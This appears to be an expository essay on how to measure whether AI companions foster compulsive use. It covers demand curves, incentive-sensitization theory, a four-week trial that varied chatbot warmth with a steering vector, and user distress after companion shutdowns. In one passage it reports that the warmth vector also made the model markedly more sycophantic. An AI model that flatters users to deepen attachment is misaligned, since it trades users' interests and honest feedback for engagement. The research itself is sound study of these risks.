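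### Asking people to work, choose or pay

Human volunteers usually earn a drug by clicking a computer mouse a set number of times. Researchers have adapted the progressive ratio to phones by having people drag a slider on a screen to earn 30 seconds with their own phone, with each turn requiring more drags than the last. These tests measure real effort, but they are slow and can offer only small amounts of the drug or phone time.

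In the multiple-choice procedure, people choose between the product and a sum of money that rises from one question to the next. The sum at which they switch to the money is the crossover point, and a higher crossover point means the product is more reinforcing. Some behavioral measures require even less of participants, such as recording whether they choose to say goodbye to an AI when given the chance.

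In a purchase task, people report how much of something they would buy at different prices. In the trial *Assessing behavioural economic demand for morphine after an acute dose*, volunteers thought back to a dose they had received about two hours earlier and wrote down how many more they would buy at each of 41 prices, from £0 to £5. They were told to assume their usual income and no access to other pain medicine. The second assumption matters because people will pay little for anything that has a free substitute. For example, a user who can switch from Replika to ChatGPT for free may refuse to pay anything for Replika even if they can't go a night without a chatbot.

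Purchase tasks are inexpensive to run and can include prices too high to charge in practice, but people may not do what they say they would. In phone research, people who said they would buy the most access when it was nearly free also did the most work for it. However, how sharply their purchases fell as the price rose was unrelated to how much they worked. This is a problem because sensitivity to price is what researchers most want to learn from these tasks.

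### The demand curve

Plotting the amount that people take against its price gives a demand curve. Researchers often summarize the curve with the exponentiated demand equation:

Q = Q0 × 10^(k(e^(−αQ0C) − 1))

- Q is the amount a person takes at cost C.
- Q0 is the amount the person takes when the product is free.
- C is the cost of one unit, in money, effort or time.
- k sets how far use can fall, in powers of ten. With k = 2, it can fall to a hundredth of Q0.
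- α (alpha) sets how quickly use falls as the cost rises. The smaller it is, the more persistent the demand.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

An older version of the equation uses the logarithm of Q, which is undefined when Q is zero. *Complex 33-beam simulated galactic cosmic radiation exposure impacts cognitive function*, an experiment in which mice worked for milk, used that version and so had to add 0.1 to every amount. The exponentiated version can include zeros, and *Use of the Exponential and Exponentiated Demand Equations*, which compared the two versions, kept them when using the exponentiated one. Zeros are common in purchase tasks because most people eventually reach a price at which they would buy nothing.

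In a hypothetical experiment, users of two companions, A and B, talk to them for 60 minutes a day when access is free (Q0 = 60). The experimenter then requires users to do small chores, such as dragging a slider, to keep talking. C is the number of chores per minute of conversation, k is 2 for both companions, and α is 0.001 for A and 0.002 for B. For A at one chore per minute, αQ0C is 0.001 × 60 × 1 = 0.06, and e^(−0.06) is about 0.942. The exponent is 2 × (0.942 − 1), or about −0.116, so predicted use is 60 × 10^(−0.116), or about 46 minutes a day.

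| Companion | α | Minutes a day, free | Minutes at C = 1 | Minutes at C = 10 | Chores a day at C = 1 | Chores a day at C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 60 | 46 | 7.5 | 46 | 75 |
| B | 0.002 | 60 | 36 | 2.4 | 36 | 24 |

The two products differ in their demand curves but would look the same in usage logs, because users spend 60 minutes on each when access is free. When the number of chores required per minute rises tenfold, A's users keep about three times as many minutes as B's. A's users also do more chores in total than before, while B's users do fewer. The total peaks at about 91 chores a day for A, when each minute requires 4.8 chores, and at about 45 for B, when each minute requires 2.4. Doubling α halves both the peak and the number of chores per minute at which it occurs.

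The difference shows that A's users will put up with more to keep talking, but not that they have lost control or that A harms them. They might have fewer friends to turn to or more free time for chores, or A might be better company. To attribute the difference to the products, an experimenter would have to assign people to A or B at random. Even then, the experiment would show only that one product reinforces use more strongly than the other.

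Values of α are comparable only when researchers use the same k. The equation also never predicts less than 0.6 minutes of use a day for either companion, however high the price, although real users would at some point stop altogether. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* lists falling to zero at high prices among the common-sense requirements for a demand curve. The fit is therefore least trustworthy at the highest prices, where a tester would look for users who will not stop.

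### What people would pay for the internet and chatbots

Demand seems somewhat connected to problematic use of digital products. *Applying behavioral economic theory to problematic Internet use* surveyed 256 adults online and found that their demand for internet access helped predict problematic internet use, even after allowing for how impatient they were for rewards and what other sources of enjoyment they had. Because this was a single survey, it cannot show whether strong demand leads to problems or the reverse.

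Most social media is free, so researchers often ask how much money people would need to give it up. *How much is social media worth?* used real auctions to measure this for Facebook, in which people named the payment they would accept to stop using it. The auction's rules made an honest bid the best strategy. The auctions avoid the main weakness of the hypothetical purchase task because the winners actually had to give up Facebook.

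The largest study of this type on chatbots used hypothetical offers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,908 American users of generative AI whether they would go without all such tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50, while the median was only $11.48, meaning that half of users would accept that amount or less. The average is much higher because a minority place a very high value on access, and 12% of respondents refused even $500.

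That 12% may not all be people in trouble, because nearly half of the sample used AI for work, and work use was associated with higher valuations. So was using AI for technical help, finding information or self-expression. A programmer who would lose a month's productivity and a person who would lose a confidant could both turn down $500. Asking about all the tools together was sensible, however, because otherwise people could have taken the money and switched to a rival tool.

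*Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025) comes closer to an abuse liability study. In it, 420 university students in Bogotá completed the multiple-choice procedure, making hypothetical choices between using AI for one, two or four weeks and receiving 10,000 to 100,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.40 to $24). The average crossover point for one week of access against immediate money was about 3,500 pesos. That is below the smallest sum offered, so most students must have chosen even that sum over access. The students also valued four weeks of access less than one week, so many probably did not weigh each offer carefully.

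Crossover points had no significant relationship with the students' scores on a dependence questionnaire. This is weak evidence that demand and dependence are unrelated, because the students showed little of either. Most sold their access at the first opportunity, and their dependence scores averaged about 65 out of 160. They mostly used ChatGPT and similar general tools. No such study of a dedicated companion app has turned up, although one may exist.

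### Separating habit from self-control

Neither chatbot study asked whether people wanted to use the product as much as they did. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found a way to measure this for social media. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using a product today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who plays the piano every evening may have a strong habit but no self-control problem, because they have no wish to break it.

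About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. Separately, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately.

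The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They effectively raised the price of an hour by $2.50, and a higher price could reduce demand for any product. The weeks after the payments ended were more informative, because without a habit, use would have gone straight back up. Instead, the group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the first three weeks and 12 minutes less in the next three.

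The limits tested self-control because nobody was paid to set them, and a person who always does what they planned gains nothing by restricting their own future use. In the group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

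Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is a larger reduction than the limits achieved, because in the model each session a person avoids also weakens the habit behind the next one. The 31% refers to excess time, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. The estimate also depends on assumptions about the shape of demand, and the participants had volunteered for the study through social media ads. They chose their limits with guidance from the surveys, and the researchers expect that offering the tool without that guidance would have had a smaller effect.

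Gentzkow concluded in SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?* that "digital addiction is real". That is a fair reading of the results under the economists' definition of addiction, but this definition also covers someone who spends 20 minutes more on Instagram than they meant to and isn't bothered by it. Compulsive use requires repeated failures of control, and we can't tell from an average over 2,000 people how many of them were compulsive users.

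### Reinforcement is not harm

People also work and pay for friends, books and medicine. A person with diabetes would give up almost anything for insulin, so demand for insulin would persist at rising prices as much as demand for any drug of abuse. Food can also match drugs in animal tests. *Time to choose* found no difference between rats' breakpoints for food and for methamphetamine, although with only six to eight rats per group it could have missed a modest one. Purchase tasks also work for hypothetical romantic partners, and demand depends on how physically attractive people find the partner. If a companion gives people some of what they get from a friend, we would expect them to be willing to pay for it.

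Economists treat willingness to pay as a measure of benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied their average by the number of American users and concluded that generative AI gives consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. A pharmacologist who found similar demand for a new pill among recreational drug users would report it as a sign of abuse potential. The economists acknowledge that their total leaves out harms such as "digital addiction", but a demand curve cannot show how much to subtract for them.

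Given this objection, strong demand for a companion should not be treated as harmful in itself. Drug regulators' practice is consistent with this, since reinforcement in rats only leads them to look more closely at a drug. A test of compulsive use needs evidence that users themselves would rather use the product less, and the limits in Allcott and colleagues' trial are one way to get it. People with diabetes do not pay to restrict their own access to insulin, and hardly anyone wants an app that stops them from seeing their friends. Repeatedly setting a midnight cutoff on a companion is a different kind of evidence from paying $20 a month for it, because it suggests that the user wants to use the companion less.

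An evaluator could offer companion users the same kind of tool and measure how much their use falls. A contented heavy user would probably ignore it, even if they would pay a lot to keep their companion. Someone who keeps talking later than they meant to might set a limit the next morning. With enough users, the evaluator could compare companions by the share of conversation that people choose to prevent, which is a much closer measure of compulsive use than a breakpoint.

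This measure needs care because some people accept a commitment device only because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they misunderstand the offer. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits in place for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. For AI companions, shame is a more serious complication. A user might cut back because a sister laughed at the relationship, even though the conversations were doing them good. The evaluator would need to ask people later why they had set the limit and whether they were glad of it.

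Commitment devices also miss people who don't realize that they have a problem. In Allcott and colleagues' trial, the comparison group repeatedly underestimated their future use, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps recently. The average error was only about six minutes a day, or 4%, but a few people could be far off even when the average error is small. A companion study could catch some of them by asking users each week how long they expect to talk the following week and checking their answers against the logs. Someone who regularly predicts half an hour a day but spends three hours is losing track of their use.

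## Measuring liking and wanting separately

People may work hard for something because they enjoy it or because they feel driven to get it, and neither a breakpoint nor a purchase task shows which. Psychologists who study addiction treat liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the motivation to seek or continue it, as separate processes. If wanting can grow while liking stays level or falls, a tester who tracked both might notice trouble with an AI companion within weeks, before many users had lost control. Kirk and colleagues built their four-week trial around this idea, which grew out of experiments on rats.

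### Rats that enjoyed sugar but would not seek it

In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine, one of the brain's signaling chemicals, produced the pleasure of a reward. Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does, so researchers can judge what it likes without making it press a lever. Berridge's team expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but the drugs had no effect on it.

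In a more drastic experiment, the researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's reward regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats became keener to get food but showed no more pleasure in eating it. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but is not necessary for liking.

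*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes evidence from people that supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

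In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge combined the work on dopamine with the discovery that some effects of a drug grow stronger with repeated use. Pharmacologists call this sensitization, and it is the reverse of tolerance. In vulnerable people, repeated use sensitizes the dopamine system, and the change can last for years after they stop. Under Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, reminders of the drug, such as a syringe or a street corner, then trigger stronger and stronger urges to take it, while the pleasure of taking it does not grow. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, sometimes on a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much.

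Rats can even develop wanting without any liking. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered an electrified rod. The shocks still hurt, but the rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

### How "wanting" differs from a stated desire

Robinson and Berridge put quotation marks around "wanting" because they mean something narrower than the everyday word. In ordinary wanting, a person has a goal in mind and could state it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* gives the form "I desire that". "Wanting" is a pull that a cue triggers, and its strength depends on what the person has learned about the cue and on the current state of their dopamine system. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it need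 not involve a conscious goal or any pleasure. Someone may sincerely want a week away from their AI companion, but hear a notification and open the app before thinking about it.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A questionnaire would have recorded no desire for cocaine that day.

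Wanting also comes in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, but start to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. So a tester who asks about urges at a fixed time each week, in a setting where the product is unavailable, may miss them.

### Objections to the theory

Robinson and Berridge's review defends their own theory of addiction, which has rivals. An older view is that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue mainly to escape withdrawal or other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people do this, but point out that cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal can be fairly mild. Other researchers attribute addiction to habit. Habit can explain why someone lights a cigarette without noticing, but it explains less well how a person finds the money, a dealer and a new plan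 every day.

Some theorists deny that addiction is ever compulsive, because people with addictions respond to incentives and often resist for a time. Robinson and Berridge reply that an urge does not have to be irresistible to lead eventually to relapse, since a person may resist it many times and still relapse the one time they give in. This reply is sensible because use can be compulsive even if control does not fail every time.

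Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting increase more than liking, so liking doesn't have to fall. The most useful criticism for a test of companions came from a critic who argued that the theory must be wrong because people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree about the evidence and accept some blame for the confusion, since a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, the people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more while their liking stayed high and stable, so a test that looked for falling liking would have missed them.

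A theory about drugs also may not apply well to conversation, because a chatbot does not act chemically on the dopamine system as cocaine does. Robinson and Berridge now think that some people become sensitized through behavior alone, and they cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers respond unusually strongly to pictures of gambling. However, these scans compare people who already have a gambling problem with people who do not, so they cannot show that repeated gambling caused the difference. To show that repeated use of a companion causes such a difference, researchers would have to follow users from their first conversations.

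### Turning warmth into a dose

Kirk and colleagues followed people from the start, and they needed to vary how warmly an AI behaved while changing as little else as possible. They did this with a steering vector. Instructing a model to be affectionate works poorly for this purpose, because a user can ask it to behave differently.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations shifts everything the model computes afterward, and so changes the character of its replies:

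a′ = a + λv

- a is the model's original activations at the chosen layer.
- v is the steering vector.
- λ (lambda) is the dose, meaning how much of the vector the researchers add.
- a′ is the activations that the next layer receives.

To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply invited a personal bond and the other avoided it. An algorithm adjusted the numbers in v until adding v made the first kind of reply more likely relative to the second, and subtracting v made it less likely. For example, if adding v doubles the probability of "I've been looking forward to hearing from you" and halves that of "How can I assist?", the ratio of the first probability to the second quadruples. The researchers did not change the model itself, Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B.

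The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Negative doses made the model cool and formal. Positive doses made it warm, and it joked, expressed feelings and told stories about itself. The model behaved as usual at 0. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as this model at a dose of 0.27.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effects of steering vectors vary from case to case and are unreliable for many behaviors. Kirk and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 297 people first. Perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, and the replies remained coherent. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only received instructions.

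The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but people who received a warmer AI probably received a more flattering one too. Comparing doses therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues ran the main trial in spring 2025 with the 2,028 UK adults from their survey, and published the results that December. They randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Half of the participants discussed their emotional and personal lives, while the rest debated government policy with an AI that argued in favor of each proposal.

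Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how likable, engaging and helpful it was from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. They earned £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed. In all, 1,820 participants reached the final session.

Another 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact. The researchers did not randomly assign people to this study or the main one, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

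#### Appeal

After the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cool one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from ratings of the warm AI, which fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cool AI, which rose by slightly more. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

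People liked the AI most when it was moderately warm, at a dose of 0.5. They responded less well to the warmest version, possibly because a machine that claims a life story and strong feelings makes them uncomfortable. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at 0.5. This makes regulation harder, because a rule against extreme warmth would not cover the most attractive dose, and typical new models are already fairly close to that dose.

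People clearly noticed the AI's memory, but it made no difference to how much they liked the AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that a companion's appeal depends on shared history, but 20 short conversations may not build enough history to matter. Even among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version thought it remembered more about them.

#### Attachment

The main measure of attachment was "separation distress", or agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher for people with a warm AI than for those with a cool one. The people with a warm AI also felt better understood, by 10 points, and were slightly more willing to confide in the AI and rely on it. Separation distress rose by almost 2 points a week across the trial, and somewhat faster with warmer AIs.

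Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% chose to do it. Those people averaged 66 out of 100 on the sadness question, compared with 36 for those who finished at once.

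The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye in the single-conversation study, compared with 44% after a month. Much of the 44% may therefore reflect ordinary politeness or curiosity. Warm and cool AIs did not differ overall, because the coldest version also received many goodbyes. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. The measure does seem to detect something that builds up over a month, but people may say goodbye because they wish to part on good terms, which is different from being unable to stay away.

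#### Health and mood

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The AI's warmth affected neither score. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect, helpful or harmful. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm AI, but this benefit shrank over the month.

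People who discussed their personal lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people in the single-conversation study, they were no worse off, and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

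### Four profiles and the "number needed to harm"

The average trends could hide different kinds of users, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person. They measured liking with the daily ratings of how likable and engaging the AI was, and wanting with the weekly question about sadness. They sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
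|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | 45.2% (aligned engagement) | 13.8% (satiation) |
| Liking falls | 23.0% (dependency) | 18.1% (aligned disengagement) |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation. To compare the risk between groups, they borrowed the "number needed to harm" from epidemiology. This is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

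Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Compared with a cool AI, a warm AI led to about one more person with the dependency profile for every 23 people, an increase of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm AI and 21% of those with a cool one had the profile. Emotional topics also added about one person in every 23 compared with policy debates. Having both a warm AI and emotional topics added about one in every 11 compared with having neither, or roughly 27% compared with 18%.

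Of the people who spent a month debating government policy with a deliberately cool chatbot, 18% had the dependency profile. Some of them may have become attached to it, but more likely the method gives this profile to many people who have nothing like dependence. Random assignment makes such false positives about equally common in every group, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the 23.0%. The evidence for an effect of warmth alone is still weak, because the one-sided test gave p = 0.025, which would be 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. The evidence for the combined effect is stronger (p = 0.002).

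The word "harm" is also too strong. In medicine, the harm in a "number needed to harm" is usually an event such as a stroke or a bleed. Here it is a combination of two trends, and the warmth that made that combination more common had no measurable effect on people's health.

### Did the trial measure "wanting"?

Sadness that something has ended is a doubtful measure of "wanting". Harvard's D3, a research institute that has summarized work on AI companions, lists separation distress as one of four signs of attachment, alongside wanting to stay close to someone, seeking comfort from them and feeling secure enough to explore the world. In addiction research, distress at losing a drug is closer to withdrawal, which Robinson and Berridge distinguish from the urge that cues trigger. A person can be sad that a holiday is over without an urge to book another. The cocaine users who pressed for a dose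 they could not feel, on the other hand, would presumably not have been sad to lose it.

Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant the end, so much of the increase may reflect a change in what the question was about. Participants were also losing a paid activity that 93.2% of them said they had enjoyed. Both points weaken the claim that wanting grew steadily with exposure, but neither explains why people with a warm AI were sadder than people with a cool one, since both groups faced the same ending.

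The profiles use only the direction of each trend, not its size, although the supplementary material also examines size. Each person gave only four weekly answers, so a bad mood on one Friday can reverse a trend. The statistical model reduces this noise by pulling each person's trend toward the average. But the average trend for sadness was upward, so the correction would move some borderline people into the "wanting rises" column.

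In the table, wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends were independent, 28% of participants (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown the dependency profile, in which wanting rises while liking falls. Only 23.0% did, so people whose wanting rose were less likely than others to have come to like the AI less. For most people, liking and wanting moved together, as they normally do with friends or hobbies.

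In the largest group, the 45.2% whose liking and wanting both rose, many people were probably healthy. Under the theory, though, people can be addicted to something they still enjoy, like the drinkers in the ten-year study. Someone whose liking rose by one point while their wanting rose much more would also be in this group. The method can therefore misclassify people in both directions, and a better one would compare how fast liking and wanting rose.

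The trial was also unlikely to reveal compulsive use, because participants talked for a few minutes at a time, on a schedule, for money. They could not open the AI whenever they wanted, so none of them could show that they were unable to stop. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a summary of a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute (Gausen, 2025), describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This description goes further than the data. Participants said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 with a warm AI, but the trial did not record whether they did.

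This stated intention is still one of the trial's better results. Kirk and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups and adjusted for what people had said beforehand, and a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The result shows that repeated contact with a warm AI makes people more open to having such a companion. In Robinson and Berridge's terms, though, the stated intention is ordinary, conscious wanting, not the cue-triggered "wanting" that they put in quotation marks.

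Kirk and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with drugs. They note that more of an addictive drug usually means more dependence, while a very warm AI put people off. They suspect the main risk for most users is displacement, in which time with an AI replaces better things, but they do not rule out more serious harm to vulnerable people.

### Evidence from 2026

Kirk and colleagues have revised their paper since it first appeared, but no direct replication of the trial seems to have been published by December 2026. Other work bears on its conclusions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to displacement by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time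 socializing. The effect on loneliness was small but still present two weeks after the group resumed using AI.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help when they didn't have it. So AI can apparently replace some human contact without users becoming attached to it. This supports Kirk and colleagues' suspicion about displacement, but a test of warmth or wanting would miss this part of the problem. Kirk and colleagues' trial probably could not have detected displacement either, because a few minutes of conversation a day displaces very little.

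They also raised the possibility of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which using a companion increases the demand for one. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this use may have made them lonelier over time. The study followed people without assigning them to use chatbots, so something else in their lives, such as a divorce, could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

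*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that was more skeptical about dependence. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. The most defensible reading of Kirk and colleagues' results is similar, that a month of short conversations with a warm AI creates a mild bond in many people but has not been shown to create a compulsion in any.

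### Other ways to measure the pull

Addiction researchers have more direct measures of "wanting", and testers could adapt several of them to companions. One is cue reactivity, which is how strongly a person responds to reminders of a product. Pictures of a drug tend to capture the attention of people addicted to it. In one study, heroin users whose attention was captured most by such pictures were more likely to relapse within three months. A meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite found that each one-unit increase in measures of craving and cue response was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

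For a companion, the cues might be the character's face, its name or the sound of a notification. A tester could mix these with similar cues from other apps and record where people look and how strong an urge they report. A strong response would show only that the companion matters to the user, since a husband's face also captures attention. The tester would therefore need to compare it with the response to friends' names and, more importantly, with a measurement from the first week to show how it had grown. The test should also take place on people's own phones in their normal surroundings, because craving tends to be weaker in an unfamiliar laboratory.

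Unprompted return is simpler to measure. After the paid part of a trial ends, the researchers could leave the AI available, stop the payments and reminders, and see who comes back. This would have been an easy addition to Kirk and colleagues' trial, and would have tested whether a stated interest in companionship leads to use. Sending notifications to a random half of users would show how much of the return depends on cues. However, people also return to things they enjoy, so return alone doesn't separate wanting from liking.

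In human abuse potential studies, researchers ask volunteers the next day whether they would take the drug again. Kirk and colleagues asked a fairly similar question about future companionship, but it concerned AI companions in general rather than the one the person had been using. Asking about the specific product would be better for comparing companions. But the answer would still be a stated desire, and people probably base it largely on how pleasant the experience was, so it may add little to a rating of liking.

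Comparing users' forecasts with their usage logs can reveal lapses of self-control, and it could also help separate liking from wanting. Each morning, users would say whether they intended to talk to the companion that day and how much they had enjoyed the last conversation. If someone keeps opening the app on days they had planned not to, usually within a minute of a notification, and rates the conversations no higher than before, the notifications are probably leading them to use it despite their plans. The test would require little more than a daily survey and could begin in a user's first week.

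## Measuring what happens when access stops

Drug researchers also learn about dependence by taking the drug away and seeing which symptoms follow. A similar test for AI companions would record how users feel and behave in the days after they lose access. Most questions about losing a companion don't cover those days. Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness as the conversations were ending, and the withdrawal items in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) are about an imagined ban. But companies have repeatedly altered or closed companions that people were using every day, and a few researchers recorded the results.

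### How drug studies test for withdrawal

For animal tests, the FDA recommends giving the drug for at least four weeks, at stable doses that match a patient's exposure, and then stopping abruptly. Researchers start observing the animals several days before the stop, to learn what is normal, and continue daily for at least a week afterward. They use a checklist of withdrawal signs for that class of drug, which are often the reverse of the drug's effects. Withdrawal from benzodiazepine sedatives, for example, can cause hyperactivity and seizures. As in the other animal tests, the positive control has to produce a stronger response than the vehicle.

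Researchers rarely need a separate study to measure withdrawal in people. At the end of a clinical trial, patients stop taking the drug, usually all at once, and researchers follow them for at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, so about 3% remains after five. Patients may fill in withdrawal scales and a daily diary, while staff compare side effects before and after patients stop. The results help doctors decide whether to lower the dose in steps, and the FDA considers them when recommending a legal class for the drug.

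Symptoms that appear after stopping the drug are hard to interpret because most of these patients were ill before they took it. For example, people with an anxiety disorder might score 60 on an anxiety scale before treatment and 35 during it. If they return to 60 after stopping and stay there, the original complaint has probably come back. If they reach 75 for ten days and then settle at 60, the extra 15 points are rebound, a temporary worsening caused by stopping. Tremor or nausea in people who had neither before is more direct evidence of withdrawal. The FDA therefore suggests using scales for both the disease and withdrawal. If a return of the disease would be dangerous, as with seizures in epilepsy, the agency may recommend a separate study in healthy volunteers, who also have no earlier complaint to confuse the result.

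For a companion, the equivalent of the score before treatment is a loneliness score from before the user installed the app. Without it, researchers can't tell whether someone who is miserable after a shutdown is worse off than before they had a companion or back where they started. Companions also have no half-life, so testers would need another way to decide how long to follow users.

### Four interruptions

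In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app after Italy's data protection authority cited reports that minors could reach sexual content. Users could still talk to their companions, so this was more like a sharp cut in dose than a complete stop. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 people from January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points. The share did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%).

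These comparisons make a good case that the change caused the outcry, but they are weak evidence of withdrawal. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so many of the people posting were angry customers. The researchers also compared posts rather than following the same people, and someone already unhappy in January may not have posted until February. Replika let existing users restore the old version in late March, but the data stop at the end of February, so they can't show whether the distress lifted.

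The Soulmate app shut down completely in 2023, with about a week's notice. The researcher Jaime Banks saw users discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. In the days before and after the closure, 58 users answered her open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. A few were merely disappointed, according to the Syracuse iSchool, where Banks works. The study shows what the loss meant to people, but without rating scales or a comparison group, it can't show how severe the distress was or how long it lasted.

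In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, with GPT-5. After protests it quickly restored the old model for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, then retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user who was "in full grief mode". *Large Language Lovers* (2026) measured the tone of posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The tone had been slowly improving. It changed only a little when GPT-5 came out, but then began to decline slowly. The study compared the tone with the forum's own earlier trend, so other changes in those months, such as stricter safety rules in ChatGPT, may have contributed.

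Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then barred them from it starting November 25, 2025, effectively giving them a short taper. No published study seems to have measured the same teenagers before and after. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some young users support stronger protection for minors but describe sudden, total bans as harmful. The age rule created a natural comparison group, because 18-year-olds kept their access and are otherwise much like 17-year-olds. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that it is easy to sign up with a false age, so many of the 17-year-olds may never have stopped.

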